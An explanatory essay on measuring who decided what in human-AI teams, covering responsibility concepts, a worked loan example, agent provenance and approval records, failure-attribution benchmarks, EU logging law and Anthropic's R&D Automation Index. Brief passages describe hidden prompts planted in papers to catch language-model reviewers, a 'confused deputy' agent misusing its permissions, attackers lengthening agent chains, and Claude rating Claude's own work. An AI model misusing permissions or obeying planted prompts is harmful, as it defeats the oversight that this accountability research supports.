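# Metrics for Accountability in Human-AI Teams: Measuring Who Decided What

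## What accountability metrics try to measure

Accountability metrics for human-AI teams measure who contributed what to a decision that a person and an AI system reached together. For example, a bank officer signs off loans on the advice of a credit model, a radiologist reads scans on which software has already marked suspicious spots, or a programmer accepts code that a language model wrote. When such a decision goes wrong, a customer, an employer or a court may want an explanation, and whoever has to give it needs to know which parts of the decision came from the person and which from the AI. To try to find out, some researchers count approvals in a log or edits in a document, others compare what a person thought before and after seeing the AI's advice, and a few ask bystanders whom they would blame.

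None of the resulting numbers measures accountability itself. To see why, it helps to be fairly pedantic about the word.

### Accountability and two kinds of responsibility

Accountability is the obligation of a person or body to explain and justify its conduct to someone who can question, judge, correct or sanction it. Work on algorithms mostly borrows this definition from the study of public administration, in particular from Bovens, whose *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) asked how to tell whether European Union officials were accountable. Bovens calls the party that must explain itself the actor and the party it answers to the forum, which might be a superior, an audit office, a court or a journalist. For him, the possibility of a sanction, even one that nobody ever imposes, separates accountability from handing over information as a courtesy. He treats transparency as only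 a prerequisite, because a body can publish everything it does without any particular forum examining it.

*Designing Accountable Systems* (Kacianka and Pretschner, 2021) compares several other definitions of accountability. In Lindberg's definition, from political science, an agent is sanctioned for failing to give an account, rather than for the action itself. The RACI chart is a practical tool for allocating work in organisations (the letters stand for responsible, accountable, consult and inform). Several people can be responsible for completing a task, but exactly one is accountable for it. A bank with such a chart can name the person accountable for a loan before anyone has applied for it, and studying how the officer and the model behaved would not change who that person is.

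Responsibility also has several senses, and the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four of them with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Karin Boxer examines in Pulman's collection *Hart on Responsibility*. Two of them matter here. Role responsibility means the duties that come with a position, whatever its holder actually contributes. The captain was responsible in this sense for the safety of his passengers, drunk or sober, because that was his job. Causal responsibility means how much the behaviour of a person or a system contributed to an outcome. The captain was responsible in this sense for the loss of the ship, since his conduct led to it. He blamed the winter storms, and though he may have been wrong, the claim makes sense because a storm can cause a shipwreck, even though it cannot have duties. A credit model is in roughly the same position as the storm. It can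 contribute to a bad loan, perhaps more than the officer did, but the duty to justify the loan stays with the officer and the bank.

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, explain how automation separates an operator's role from their causal influence on outcomes. An operator may hold the role without the authority to act, or have the authority but be unable to tell when to use it because the system is so opaque. Even an operator who is free to overrule the system can have little effect on how often things go wrong, because so much depends on the machine and on chance. The law may still hold that operator fully responsible. Douer and Meyer therefore compute the human's unique contribution as a share between 0 and 1, which measures causal responsibility and does not change the operator's role.

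### How far a number can reach

*Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who says accountability involves establishing facts, assigning causality and responsibility, setting and applying standards, and having the capacity to sanction. Measurement helps establish facts and causality, but it cannot supply the standard or the person with the power to sanction.

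The metrics therefore measure preconditions for accountability: whether there is a record of what happened, whether the person who answers for the decision made a real contribution to it, and, if their job was to check the AI, whether they actually checked. A bank that does badly on any of these will struggle to give an honest account of its loans, but doing well doesn't ensure that anyone will ask for one.

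Research on human-AI teams has mostly not asked who decided what. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited this literature in *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, reading papers in full because they suspected that titles and abstracts mislead. They gathered 435 records, removed 16 duplicates and alternate versions, and chose 86 of the remaining 419. Three coders recorded who the people in each study were, who could overrule the AI, who saw its output, what was at stake and which outcomes the paper reported. The coders had to cite a passage to support their interpretations. Because the team picked the 86 papers to cover varied arrangements, the counts describe those papers and cannot show how common anything is in the field.

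Few of the papers included accountability among their outcome terms. A keyword rule sorted these terms into levels, and the "institutional" level covered accountability, responsibility attribution, governance, oversight and contestation. Institutional terms appeared in 3 of 27 papers about one person working with an AI and 4 of 23 papers about teams of several people. The rule detected only vocabulary, so a paper that mentioned accountability in passing counted as much as one that measured it. Two of the 86 papers studied a governance setting.

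The more damaging finding is probably that only 20 of the 86 papers specified who could see the AI's output. Shi and colleagues argue that logging this output creates accountability only if the record reaches someone who can question, correct or sanction the decision, and if it is clear who keeps control. The same log can help colleagues coordinate, or it can become surveillance if a manager sees it. The audit did not test this theoretical argument, and readers could seldom apply it to the 86 papers because most of them don't specify the audience. Authority (who can act on, contest or override the AI's output) was also hard to determine. Before adjudication, two of the coders compared their entries for 15 papers and agreed on authority for a third of them.

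Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, considers the opposite problem, in which records exist but do not settle who is accountable. One scientist reviews a conference paper, forms an opinion and has a language model polish the wording. Another submits objections that the model generated and that the reviewer could not defend if challenged. Both used AI, and both are formally responsible for their reviews. In 2026 the machine-learning conference ICML ran a reviewing track that banned language models. It later reported using hidden prompts to find violations, which led to hundreds of desk rejections. This method helps enforce the ban, but it does not distinguish reviewers who understood the paper from those who did not. Ye concludes that traces of contribution are evidence for a decision about accountability, which somebody still has to make.

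Ye's position paper uses illustrative cases and has no data of its own, but it raises a practical worry for anyone designing a metric. Workers who expect a trace to reduce their professional credit have a reason to switch to tools that leave none, and if they do, the record gets worse because someone uses it.

### Trust, reliance and the right answer

Reliance is behaviour: the observable use of an AI's advice in a decision. Asking people how much they trust the AI measures an attitude instead. Lee and See's much-cited review *Trust in automation* (2004) describes trust as guiding reliance, especially when a system is too complicated for its users to understand completely. According to *Trust Us*, the two papers that researchers cite most often define trust differently, one as an attitude and the other as an intention, with perceived risk lying between the two. Both definitions describe a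 person's state before they act.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between scores on a trust questionnaire and the tendency to follow the AI's recommendation. The scores accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in agreement with the advice, which is far too little to determine whether a particular officer followed a particular piece of advice. People with higher scores also tended to make less use of the underlying evidence (a correlation of −0.29), so a high trust score is not necessarily a good sign.

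People sometimes rely on AI systems they distrust. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) complained of hallucinations and weak mathematics but still relied on the AI heavily, partly because of social barriers to asking a human expert. This finding comes from interviews and think-aloud sessions, so it shows that such reliance can happen but not how often. In *From Accuracy to Readiness*, Min Hun Lee (2026) gives time pressure and organisational expectations as further reasons why people follow systems they say they distrust. Behaviour is what counts for accountability, because a loan officer who follows a system's advice to refuse a loan affects the customer in the same way whether or not the officer trusts the system.

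A metric has construct validity if it measures the thing it is named after. It can be precise, easy to collect and repeatable without being valid in this sense. The study with the 0.425 correlation labels its trust questionnaire "subjective reliance", which a hurried reader could mistake for a measure of reliance itself. Kacianka and Pretschner report a worse problem from an earlier survey of computer science, in which systems often had some feature that was simply labelled accountability.

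Many measures of reliance also need ground truth, meaning the correct answer against which to score a decision. Laboratory researchers get it by choosing tasks whose answers they already know. Lenders can't learn whether refusing an applicant was a mistake, because the applicant never gets the chance to repay. For moral and personal questions, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes, there may be no single correct answer. Even where ground truth exists, a model's accuracy doesn't measure how its advice affects people, who sometimes start with the right answer and abandon it after seeing wrong advice.

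### The judge-advisor protocol

Suppose the model recommends approval and the officer approves. The officer may have followed the recommendation or may have already favored approval, and the final decision looks the same either way. In general, finished work doesn't show who decided what. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) describes a student who types every word of an essay whose central thesis the AI proposed.

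The judge-advisor protocol gets around this problem by making the person decide twice. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for example, participants read a profile of somebody, made a yes-or-no prediction about that person and rated their own confidence. They then saw the AI's prediction with an explanation, and had to prove they had read it by selecting the features the AI had highlighted. Then they predicted again. Researchers measure reliance by comparing the first answer with the last. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces the design to research on how people take advice from other people, and dates the surge of AI studies to around 2020. Most of those studies used models that predict a label, which suits tasks like loan decisions better than tasks like writing an essay.

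Recording a person's judgment before they see the AI's output adds a step that ordinary work lacks, and that step may change the work. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) still proposes it for accountants, with an interface that hides the language model's output until the professional has recorded an estimate, the evidence behind it and a confidence level. The paper leaves open whether this curbs harmful reliance or merely anchors people to their own first mistake. Without the step, researchers have to work from whatever traces people leave. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that chat records preserve what users typed next but mostly miss what they believed or went on to decide.

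### A hundred loan decisions

The following data are invented so that nothing is missing. A loan officer reads an application and makes an initial decision on whether to approve it, then sees a model's advice and makes the final decision. The right answer is known for every applicant.

| Officer's first judgment | Model's advice | Cases | What the officer does | Finally right | Finally wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
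| Right | Right | 60 | Keeps the judgment in all 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | Keeps it in 4, switches in 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | Switches in 16, keeps it in 4 | 16 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Keeps the judgment in all 10 | 0 | 10 |
| **Total** | | **100** | | **80** | **20** |

The officer alone would have been right in 70 cases and the model alone in 80. The model advises approval in 50 cases and refusal in 50, and the officer goes against the advice in 4 cases of each kind. The officer signs all 100 decisions.

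Going by signatures, the officer made every decision. But for each of the 6 loans in the second row where the officer had the right answer, saw wrong advice and switched, a file with only the final decision would show an officer's mistake. If the file also held the model's advice, it would show that the officer and the model made the same mistake. Only a file that also held the officer's first judgment would show that the officer had the right answer and gave it up. The totals also reveal little about who decided. The team is right exactly as often as the model alone, because the officer correctly overruled wrong advice in 4 decisions and got 4 others wrong where the advice was right.

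## Tracing the decisions of software agents back to a person

The loan officer's file is one of the simplest cases, because one person reads one model's advice and signs. Decisions made by software agents are harder to trace. An agent here is a program built on a language model that plans a task, calls other programs to carry it out and sometimes hands parts of the work to other agents. A person may have typed a single sentence at the start, or approved the agent months earlier, without ever seeing the step that went wrong. Finding out who decided what means working backwards through the records.

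Traceability is the degree to which records link an action to the inputs, versions, approvals and people behind it. For a software agent, this means linking a person's approval to the exact system they approved, and linking each action to whoever the agent was acting for.

### Which system did somebody approve?

In *From Traceability to Justifiability*, Azarang (2026) examined the link between approvals and systems when AI agents write most of the code and people keep the authority to release it. He studies what he calls promotions, in which a team moves a system from one environment to another, usually from testing into live use.

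Azarang separates three levels of record. Provenance is where something came from. Traceability, in his narrower use of the word, is how items relate to each other, such as which test belongs to which release. Justifiability is whether the evidence available at the time was good enough to promote the release. Only a justifiability check can stop the release.

His starting example is a pipeline (an automated sequence that builds, tests and releases software) that authorised a promotion using evidence that could not identify what it was about. The identity field was empty in all fourteen evidence records. The one remaining identifier referred to the slot in which the software ran, and two different releases shared that slot name. The pipeline's own checks did not flag the problem.

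The example depends on the difference between nominal and content-addressed references. A nominal reference is a label that people maintain by convention, like "version 7" or "latest", and it can stop matching the thing it refers to. A content-addressed reference is a digest, a short string that a program computes from the thing itself, so changing one comma produces a different digest. In the organisation with the empty fields, one file listed correct digests throughout, but its release name had been wrong for twelve releases in a row. Classifying such a file as simply "traceable" or "not traceable" would be misleading.

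For AI systems, the digest may need to cover more than source code. An agent's behaviour depends on its source code, model version, instructions, the documents it can retrieve, tool definitions, runtime configuration and environment, which Azarang collectively calls the behavioural tuple. If a supplier replaced the underlying model, a bank could get different loan recommendations without any change to its own software. Azarang concedes that an ordinary digest of the code is enough if none of the other parts can change independently of it.

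A promotion is justifiable, on his account, when four conditions hold:

- **Artifact continuity:** the team deploys exactly the package that it evaluated.
- **Behavioural continuity:** the whole tuple that the team evaluated is the one now running.
- **Evidence continuity:** the test results come from that tuple and not from a predecessor. Reusing last month's evaluation after rewriting the instructions breaks this condition.
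- **Authority continuity:** somebody entitled to approve the promotion approved this system, for this scope, in the right order relative to the evidence.

A check for behavioural continuity that compared everything would report a break at every promotion from test to live, because the two environments are supposed to differ. Azarang therefore fixes in advance which parts must match (including the code, its dependencies, the instructions, the model names and the guardrail policy) and which may vary, such as the environment label.

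Authority continuity is a formal condition about who approved what, and when. Someone who approved an action without reading anything can satisfy it, and Azarang says explicitly that it does not require approvers to consider what they approve.

### What the platforms record by default

A team can check these conditions only if its tools keep the necessary records. Azarang surveyed the documentation of 47 platforms: 20 that build and release ordinary software, such as GitHub Actions and Jenkins, and 27 that serve models or run agents, such as Amazon Bedrock, Hugging Face and the OpenAI and Anthropic platforms. He looked for four kinds of record on each platform, giving 188 cells, each graded twice. A record counted as default if the platform keeps it whenever anyone uses the mechanism, and as opt-in if someone must first turn on a separate feature.

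| What the platform records by default | Build-and-release platforms (of 20) | Model and agent platforms (of 27) |
|---|---|---|
| Digest of the software package or model | 5 | 7 |
| Who approved a deployment, and when | 13 | 8 |
| Provenance of builds, models or agent configurations | 0 | 11 |
| Content-addressed identity of model, instructions, tools and configuration together | 0 | 0 |

The last row is Azarang's main result. Sixteen of the 27 model and agent platforms do save all or most of the tuple by default under a fixed version number, but that number is still a nominal reference. On Vercel, for example, a team can change the routing rules that determine which model answers without deploying anything new, so the deployment's behaviour changes but its identity doesn't. Google's Vertex AI keeps revisions that nobody can alter, but they contain storage addresses, and the contents at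 those addresses can change.

The approval row may matter more for establishing who decided what. Fourteen of the 27 model and agent platforms have no approval record, typically because they have no approval step separate from deployment. Several record who requested a deployment but not who approved it. One overwrites its "last modified by" field at every later edit, so an investigator looking for the approver would find the most recent editor instead. Google's Cloud Build, one of the conventional systems, keeps a complete record of the approver's account, the time, the decision and a comment.

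These counts come from a single-author preprint and describe what vendors document, which may differ from what their platforms do. Azarang discloses that he used a language model, Anthropic's Claude, for both the gradings and their blind repetitions. Two sessions of a language model are probably less independent than two human graders, since an error they share would look like agreement. On the last row, the two passes agreed for 43 of the 47 platforms. For the other four, the first pass found a default record and the blind pass did not, and Azarang counted all four as having none. The zero is at least easy to challenge, because one platform that keeps such a record by default would refute it.

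### What thirty repositories published

In his other study, Azarang examined what 30 public GitHub projects publish. He chose 15 because they had adopted attestation tooling, which produces a signed statement tying a file's digest to the build that made it. The other 15 were highly active projects. He graded each project from 0 to 4 on how much assurance its release process declares, and again on how much of that assurance an outsider could confirm from the published evidence. The table gives the results for the 15 adopters.

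| Depth | What has to happen before a release | Adopters declaring this depth | Adopters whose evidence showed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | An entitled person approves, without needing evidence | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | An automated check passes, but nothing ties its result to a particular artifact | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | The check passes, and a digest ties its result to the artifact | 15 | 5 |
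| 4 | As at depth 3, and the person's approval refers to that same artifact | 0 | 0 |
| – | Undetermined | – | 8 |

The scale only ranks depths, so the step from 1 to 2 need not equal the step from 2 to 3. Depths 1 and 2 are not even properly ranked, because a person's approval and an automated check assure different things. Azarang selected the 15 adopters for declaring depth 3, so the fact that they all declared it is not a finding.

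Seven of the 15 adopters published nothing checkable on GitHub. Their releases there contained only source code, not the built files that an attestation would describe. Those files are probably on public package registries, where they may well link to attestations as promised, but Azarang did not look there. An eighth adopter was also undetermined. Of the seven he could measure, five had done what they declared, and anyone could trace a released file to its attestation. That is a third of all adopters, or five sevenths of the measurable ones. Seven cases are too few to say much about projects in general.

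The count of seven depends on a rule that Azarang added after the grading. He had first treated these projects as lacking digests, but an outside check led him to see that they had no built files to digest. He then changed nine grades across both groups from a measured depth to "undetermined", so that missing evidence no longer counted as failure. The rule seems right, though its timing deserves some suspicion. The two grading passes agreed on only 19 of the 30 depths that projects had achieved, but both identified the same five successful adopters before any reconciliation.

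None of the 30 projects declared depth 4, the only level at which a person's approval refers to an identified artifact. GitHub shows some approval settings only to administrators, so a few projects may do better than an outsider can see. The projects all release conventional software packages, and Azarang acknowledges that nobody has yet measured this for releases in which the model, the instructions and the tools are the product.

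### Who stands behind a single action

Even if a company solves all of this and can prove which agent its manager approved, it still needs to link each of the agent's actions separately to a person.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five layers through which authority passes: the human user, the organisation that deploys the agent, the main agent that plans the work, any sub-agents, and the tool that carries out the action. The user who made the request, the agent that chose the action, the program that holds the password and the service that receives the call can all be different. A log that contains only the account name may therefore point to somebody who had nothing to do with the action. Security researchers have long used the term "confused deputy" for an intermediary that uses its own broad permissions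 to do something the requester had no right to do.

*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) proposes a six-field attribution record for every action. Suppose an office manager asks a purchasing system for new laptops and the order comes to €62,000. The company has two rules from Besanson's simulation, which require approval for orders above €50,000 and a review of first-time suppliers.

| Field | Entry for the laptop order |
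|---|---|
| Call chain, starting with whoever asked | Office manager, coordinating agent, ordering agent |
| Planner, which selected the action | Coordinating agent |
| Executor, which issued the call | Ordering agent |
| Tool | Purchase-order system |
| Authority | Buying IT equipment |
| Rules checked, with outcomes | €50,000 limit: triggered, sent to the finance director; supplier review: not triggered |

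The authority field lists only the actions that everyone in the chain has permission to take. If the office manager may buy equipment and travel, and the ordering agent may buy equipment and furniture, the order goes ahead under the authority to buy equipment. Delegation can shrink this set but never enlarge it, and if nothing is left, the system refuses to act. The last field leads to the finance director, whose ruling the system also stores. With all six fields, an auditor can tell an order that a person approved from one that the agents placed on their own, which would be impossible from a summary saying only that "the agent" decided to buy laptops.

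Besanson describes "attribution dilution", in which every action in a long chain of agents has a complete record but, after enough hand-offs, nobody can see how it relates to the person who started the work. He proposes storing the records as a tree, so that each agent's actions stay attached to the request that caused them, and forbidding agents from summarising the records of the agents below them. He admits that if an agent can decide for itself whether to call another agent, an attacker who influences that choice could still lengthen the chain on purpose.

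Besanson tested the design in 50 runs of 1,000 simulated purchase orders each, and a checking program found no structural discrepancies in the records. But the same framework produced the records and defined the check. The check's only requirements concerning people are that the chain isn't empty and that some authority remains at the end of it, so a record naming the wrong office manager would pass. The rest of the experiment counted broken purchasing rules and did not test whether an investigator could use the records to find the right person.

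*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang et al., 2026) argues that nobody can assign responsibility for an agent's harms without records of this kind. It considers cases where several add-ons each pass a safety review but break a regulation in combination. Its formula weights each party's responsibility in proportion to its causal contribution, provided that the party could reasonably have foreseen the harm. The paper defines causal contribution by comparing the outcome with what would have happened without that party's decisions. Any remaining responsibility goes to the institutions that should have closed the gap.

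This is convincing for causal responsibility, since without a trace no one can tell which combination of add-ons caused the damage. It doesn't hold for role responsibility, which a company can assign in advance, for example with a RACI chart. The foreseeability condition also depends on what a reasonable person in that position should have expected, which logs don't record.

### Finding the responsible step in a log

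Even complete logs can be too long for anyone to read, so researchers have tried to automate the search for the step that went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang et al., 2025) defines this task and introduces a benchmark for it called Who&When. A program receives the transcript of a failed run by a team of agents and must identify the agent and the step responsible.

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) gives the two usual scores. Step accuracy is the share of failed runs in which the program picks the labelled step, which is the earliest one whose error ultimately causes the failure. Agent accuracy is the share in which the chosen step belongs to the right agent. Agent accuracy is easier to achieve because an agent may speak many times in one transcript, and picking any of its turns counts as correct. *Seeing the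 Whole Elephant* (2026) adds a version of step accuracy that also accepts near misses. This makes sense for debugging, but a near miss can be a serious mistake for accountability, since a nearby step may belong to someone else.

The original results were poor. When GPT-4o read the whole transcript at once, it found the right agent in 51 per cent of runs by automatically assembled teams and 53 per cent of runs by hand-built teams. It found the right step in 14 and 4 per cent of those runs respectively, while random guessing would have found it in 19 and 4 per cent. Prompting the model to go through the log step by step, or to halve it repeatedly, also found the right step less often than guessing for the automatically assembled teams, but more often for the hand-built ones.

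*Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures alongside results for its own method, which found the exact step in 24 per cent of the first kind of run and 16 per cent of the second. It is hard to say whether anyone has done better, because the comparison omits at least nine benchmarks and methods that followed Who&When, which are listed in the survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026). It also omits AgenTracer, a model trained on about 2,500 labelled failures, according to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026). A method that finds the exact step in only 16 to 24 per cent of runs is too unreliable to justify disciplining an employee.

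There is some dispute about what the low scores mean. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure often has several defensible explanations, so a benchmark that accepts only one step per run penalises reasonable answers. When the researchers sampled a language model's answer repeatedly and compared the results with the views of several human experts, the model did well. I find the argument plausible, since people who meet to discuss what went wrong on a project rarely all agree on which step was at fault. But it makes the scores less useful for accountability, because someone still has to choose from a ranked list of reasonable explanations.

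Who&When Pro, a larger successor, avoids the disagreement by creating its failures deliberately. *ReCast* (2026) reports that the makers of Who&When Pro took successful runs, inserted one error into each and kept those that then failed. This gave them 12,326 failed runs with known causes. Real failures can have more than one cause, and a program that finds planted errors may not find those that occur naturally.

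All of these benchmarks are designed for failed runs in which there is one thing to find. An auditor may instead have several questions about an action that went fine. Liu and colleagues use the example of a customer-service agent that cancels a flight reservation. If the auditor asks which policy the cancellation rested on, the chain starts at a rule about the number of passengers and runs through the steps in which the agent applied it and the customer confirmed. The chain for where the reservation number came from starts at the customer's request. Both chains are correct, but the first leads to the company that wrote the policy and the second to the customer who supplied the number.

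Query-conditioned attribution takes the auditor's question as an input. Companies often can't look inside the model that acted, so the method uses three small open models in its place. For each question, it writes an alternative action that omits the detail the auditor asked about, such as one that proceeds without committing to a reservation number. It then measures how sensitive each small model's choice between the two actions is to each word of the history. A word's weight is its sensitivity × exp(relevance / τ), where relevance measures the word's similarity to the question and τ sets how strongly that similarity counts. The method ranks the steps by their total word weights, corrected for length. If all three models rank the same step first, the method selects that step. Otherwise, another language model chooses among their top candidates.

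On 1,041 test questions, this method found the right source 64.5 per cent of the time, compared with 60.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best large model that Liu and colleagues tried. The rankings also changed with the question. In one test, the researchers kept the log and the action the same but asked about something else. The method's score for the original source fell from 0.671 to 0.355, on a scale where 1 means that the right step always comes first. Its score for the source that the new question was about was 0.695.

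The right source is only the start of the chain, and the method recovered all the intermediate steps for about 30 per cent of the questions. The logs came from simulated interactions, and each test question had exactly one labelled source, which may not be true of real questions. Liu and colleagues warn that their chains describe evidence in the visible history and do not assign responsibility to individuals.

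### How many organisations can trace an agent to a person?

Strata, a company that sells identity management for AI agents, says that only 28 per cent of organisations can trace what their agents do back to a human sponsor. The figure comes from the Cloud Security Alliance's survey report *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026). Strata commissioned the report, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire.

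In its press release, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) words the finding differently, saying that 28 per cent can reliably trace agent actions "to a human or system across all environments". An organisation that can trace every action to a server but not to a person would fit that description. If respondents took the wording literally, the share that can trace actions to a person is at most 28 per cent and could be much lower. The 285 respondents were IT and security professionals who answered online in September and October 2025, and nobody tested their claims.

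The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68 per cent of organisations could not clearly tell agents' activity from people's. Another vendor, Aembit, commissioned and financed the survey, according to Business Wire. Both sponsors benefit if the problem looks large, though that does not make their numbers wrong.

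### What the law requires of logs

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has been substantially modified, and support monitoring once the system is on the market and in use. Systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals count as high-risk, so the bank's model would normally fall under this article.

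Article 12 sets minimum log contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, where the logs must identify the people who verified the results. A bank could therefore meet the logging duty for credit decisions by recording what its model did but not which officer acted on its output, although other duties, such as human oversight under Article 14, may give it reasons to record more.

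The duty does not apply yet because the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The earlier date applies to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, and the later one applies to AI in products that already have their own safety legislation.

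### A perfect trace of the hundred loans

Suppose the bank does more than the law requires and keeps a digest of the exact model, instructions and configuration behind each recommendation, along with a record of who approved the model and who signed each loan. Even with this perfect trace, the bank could not distinguish the officer from a colleague who accepted every recommendation without opening an application. Both would appear in the records for all 100 loan decisions, and the colleague would also have been right in 80 cases, because the model was.

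Failure attribution at least gives different answers for different loans, but the answers depend on where the log begins. When each of the 20 wrong decisions is blamed on whoever made the earliest recorded mistake, and the log includes the officer's first judgment, the officer is blamed for 14 (the 10 where both were wrong and the 4 where the officer rejected correct advice) and the model for 6. In ordinary work nobody records that first judgment, so the log begins with the model's advice, and the model is blamed for 16 and the officer for 4.

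## Counting how much of the work the AI leads or writes

AI companies have recently published single percentages for how much of their own work their models do. These figures are much coarser than a loan-by-loan review of whether the officer or the model was to blame for each bad loan. Anthropic says that in August 2026 its model Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. It also says that by May Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code accepted into the company's shared codebase. The two figures are far apart because one counts the work Claude led and the other counts the code it wrote.

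### What it takes for an AI to lead

The 26 per cent comes from the R&D Automation Index, a prototype that Anthropic released in September 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the Index alongside measurements of how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. The purpose is to let the public follow how far AI has taken over AI development, so using the Index to determine who decided what is a secondary use.

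The scale behind it comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch listed over sixty tasks in AI research and rated how far it thought current AI automates each one, from 0 to 5. Anthropic applied the scale to its own work. The descriptions below follow Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and the third row was calculated by subtraction, since Anthropic put more than 90 per cent of the work at AL3 or above.

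| Level | What the AI does | Share of measured AI R&D at Anthropic, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL5, fully autonomous | Identifies a problem, then develops, tests and deploys a solution with no person involved | 0% |
| AL4, "leads" | Completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Does large portions of a task under close human direction | More than 64% |
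| AL0 to AL2 | Anything from nothing to assistance | Less than 10% |

The share of work that Claude is reported to lead depends heavily on the level at which "leading" begins. If it began at AL3, Claude would lead more than 90 per cent of the work, and if it began at AL5, none. Readers can also misread the figures because they overlap. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that Claude leads 26 per cent of the work and "also collaborates" on about 90 per cent, but the second figure includes the first.

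AL3 and AL4 differ in how closely a person directs the work, which can be hard to judge even with a full description of a project. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a project from April 2026 in which Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed roughly 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best achievable performance in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent, over 800 cumulative hours, although the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The agents designed every experiment themselves, which suggests that they led the work, but people set the goal by choosing the problem and writing the scoring rubric. If the research turned out to have pursued the wrong goal, those people would be the ones to ask about it.

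### Claude as the rater of Claude's work

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the most detail on the method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other internal documents. It organised them into a tree of 542 nodes, 378 of which are the most specific kinds of task. Claude then investigated how people and AI carry out these tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

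Turning the ratings into one percentage also requires weights, which the report leaves out. Different weights could give very different percentages. Suppose a company's only tasks are writing tests, which it does 900 times a month, and deciding what to train next, which it does 10 times. If the AI leads all the test-writing and none of the deciding, it leads 50 per cent of the kinds of task and 99 per cent of the individual tasks. Weighted by how much each task affects the final model, its share might be tiny. Somebody investigating a bad training decision would care only about the 10 deciding tasks, and neither the 50 nor the 99 per cent figure shows who led them.

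The records used for rating may also favour the AI. An agent's work leaves a transcript, while a researcher can reject a bad idea without writing anything in Slack. A rater who sees only the records could then give people too little credit for directing the work. Anthropic has not published a test of this, so the size of any effect is unknown.

Using Claude to rate Claude is the more obvious worry. According to BusinessToday's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic itself acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work and the lack of standard methods. It did check for a related bias in an earlier experiment. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a poor path, asked various Claude models what they would have done next, and had another Claude judge whether the human's choice or the model's was better. The judge preferred the best model's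 suggestion 64 per cent of the time. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's next move had been strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time, so it didn't simply favour Claude's suggestions. This is mildly reassuring about the Index, though choosing the better of two suggestions is different from rating how closely somebody directed a task.

The best remedy would be for people outside the company to rate a sample of the same tasks, but nobody appears to have done so. The closest substitute is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had unusually deep access. Its evidence included staff surveys, counts of code, documents on autonomous research and about 15 interviews, according to the summary quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI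 in 2027*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It also heard that the speed-up came mainly from AI assisting people rather than from AI working fully autonomously.

That fits the pattern in the table, with most of the work at AL3 and none at AL5. But METR set out to measure speed, and an AI could lead a quarter of all tasks without speeding anything up if those tasks were unimportant. Readers can't re-examine the evidence either, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check but defended them by saying the details could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).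 Anthropic has separately promised to embed outside evaluators who will monitor metrics like the Index. For now, the 26 per cent is a company's own number. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, says public knowledge of the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

### Lines of code and hours of work

Authorship is easier to count than leadership because a program can attribute each line of code to whoever produced it, but definitions vary. Anthropic can attribute over 80 per cent of the lines it merges to production to Claude. Its leaders have publicly estimated 90 per cent or more, but they included scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers the lower figure conservative because its attribution system misses some of Claude's lines and the remaining share includes automatically generated code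 that nobody typed. Google's figure, 75 per cent in April 2026, is for new code. Both companies reported their own figures, and the difference between 75 and 80 per cent does not show which company's engineers make more of the decisions.

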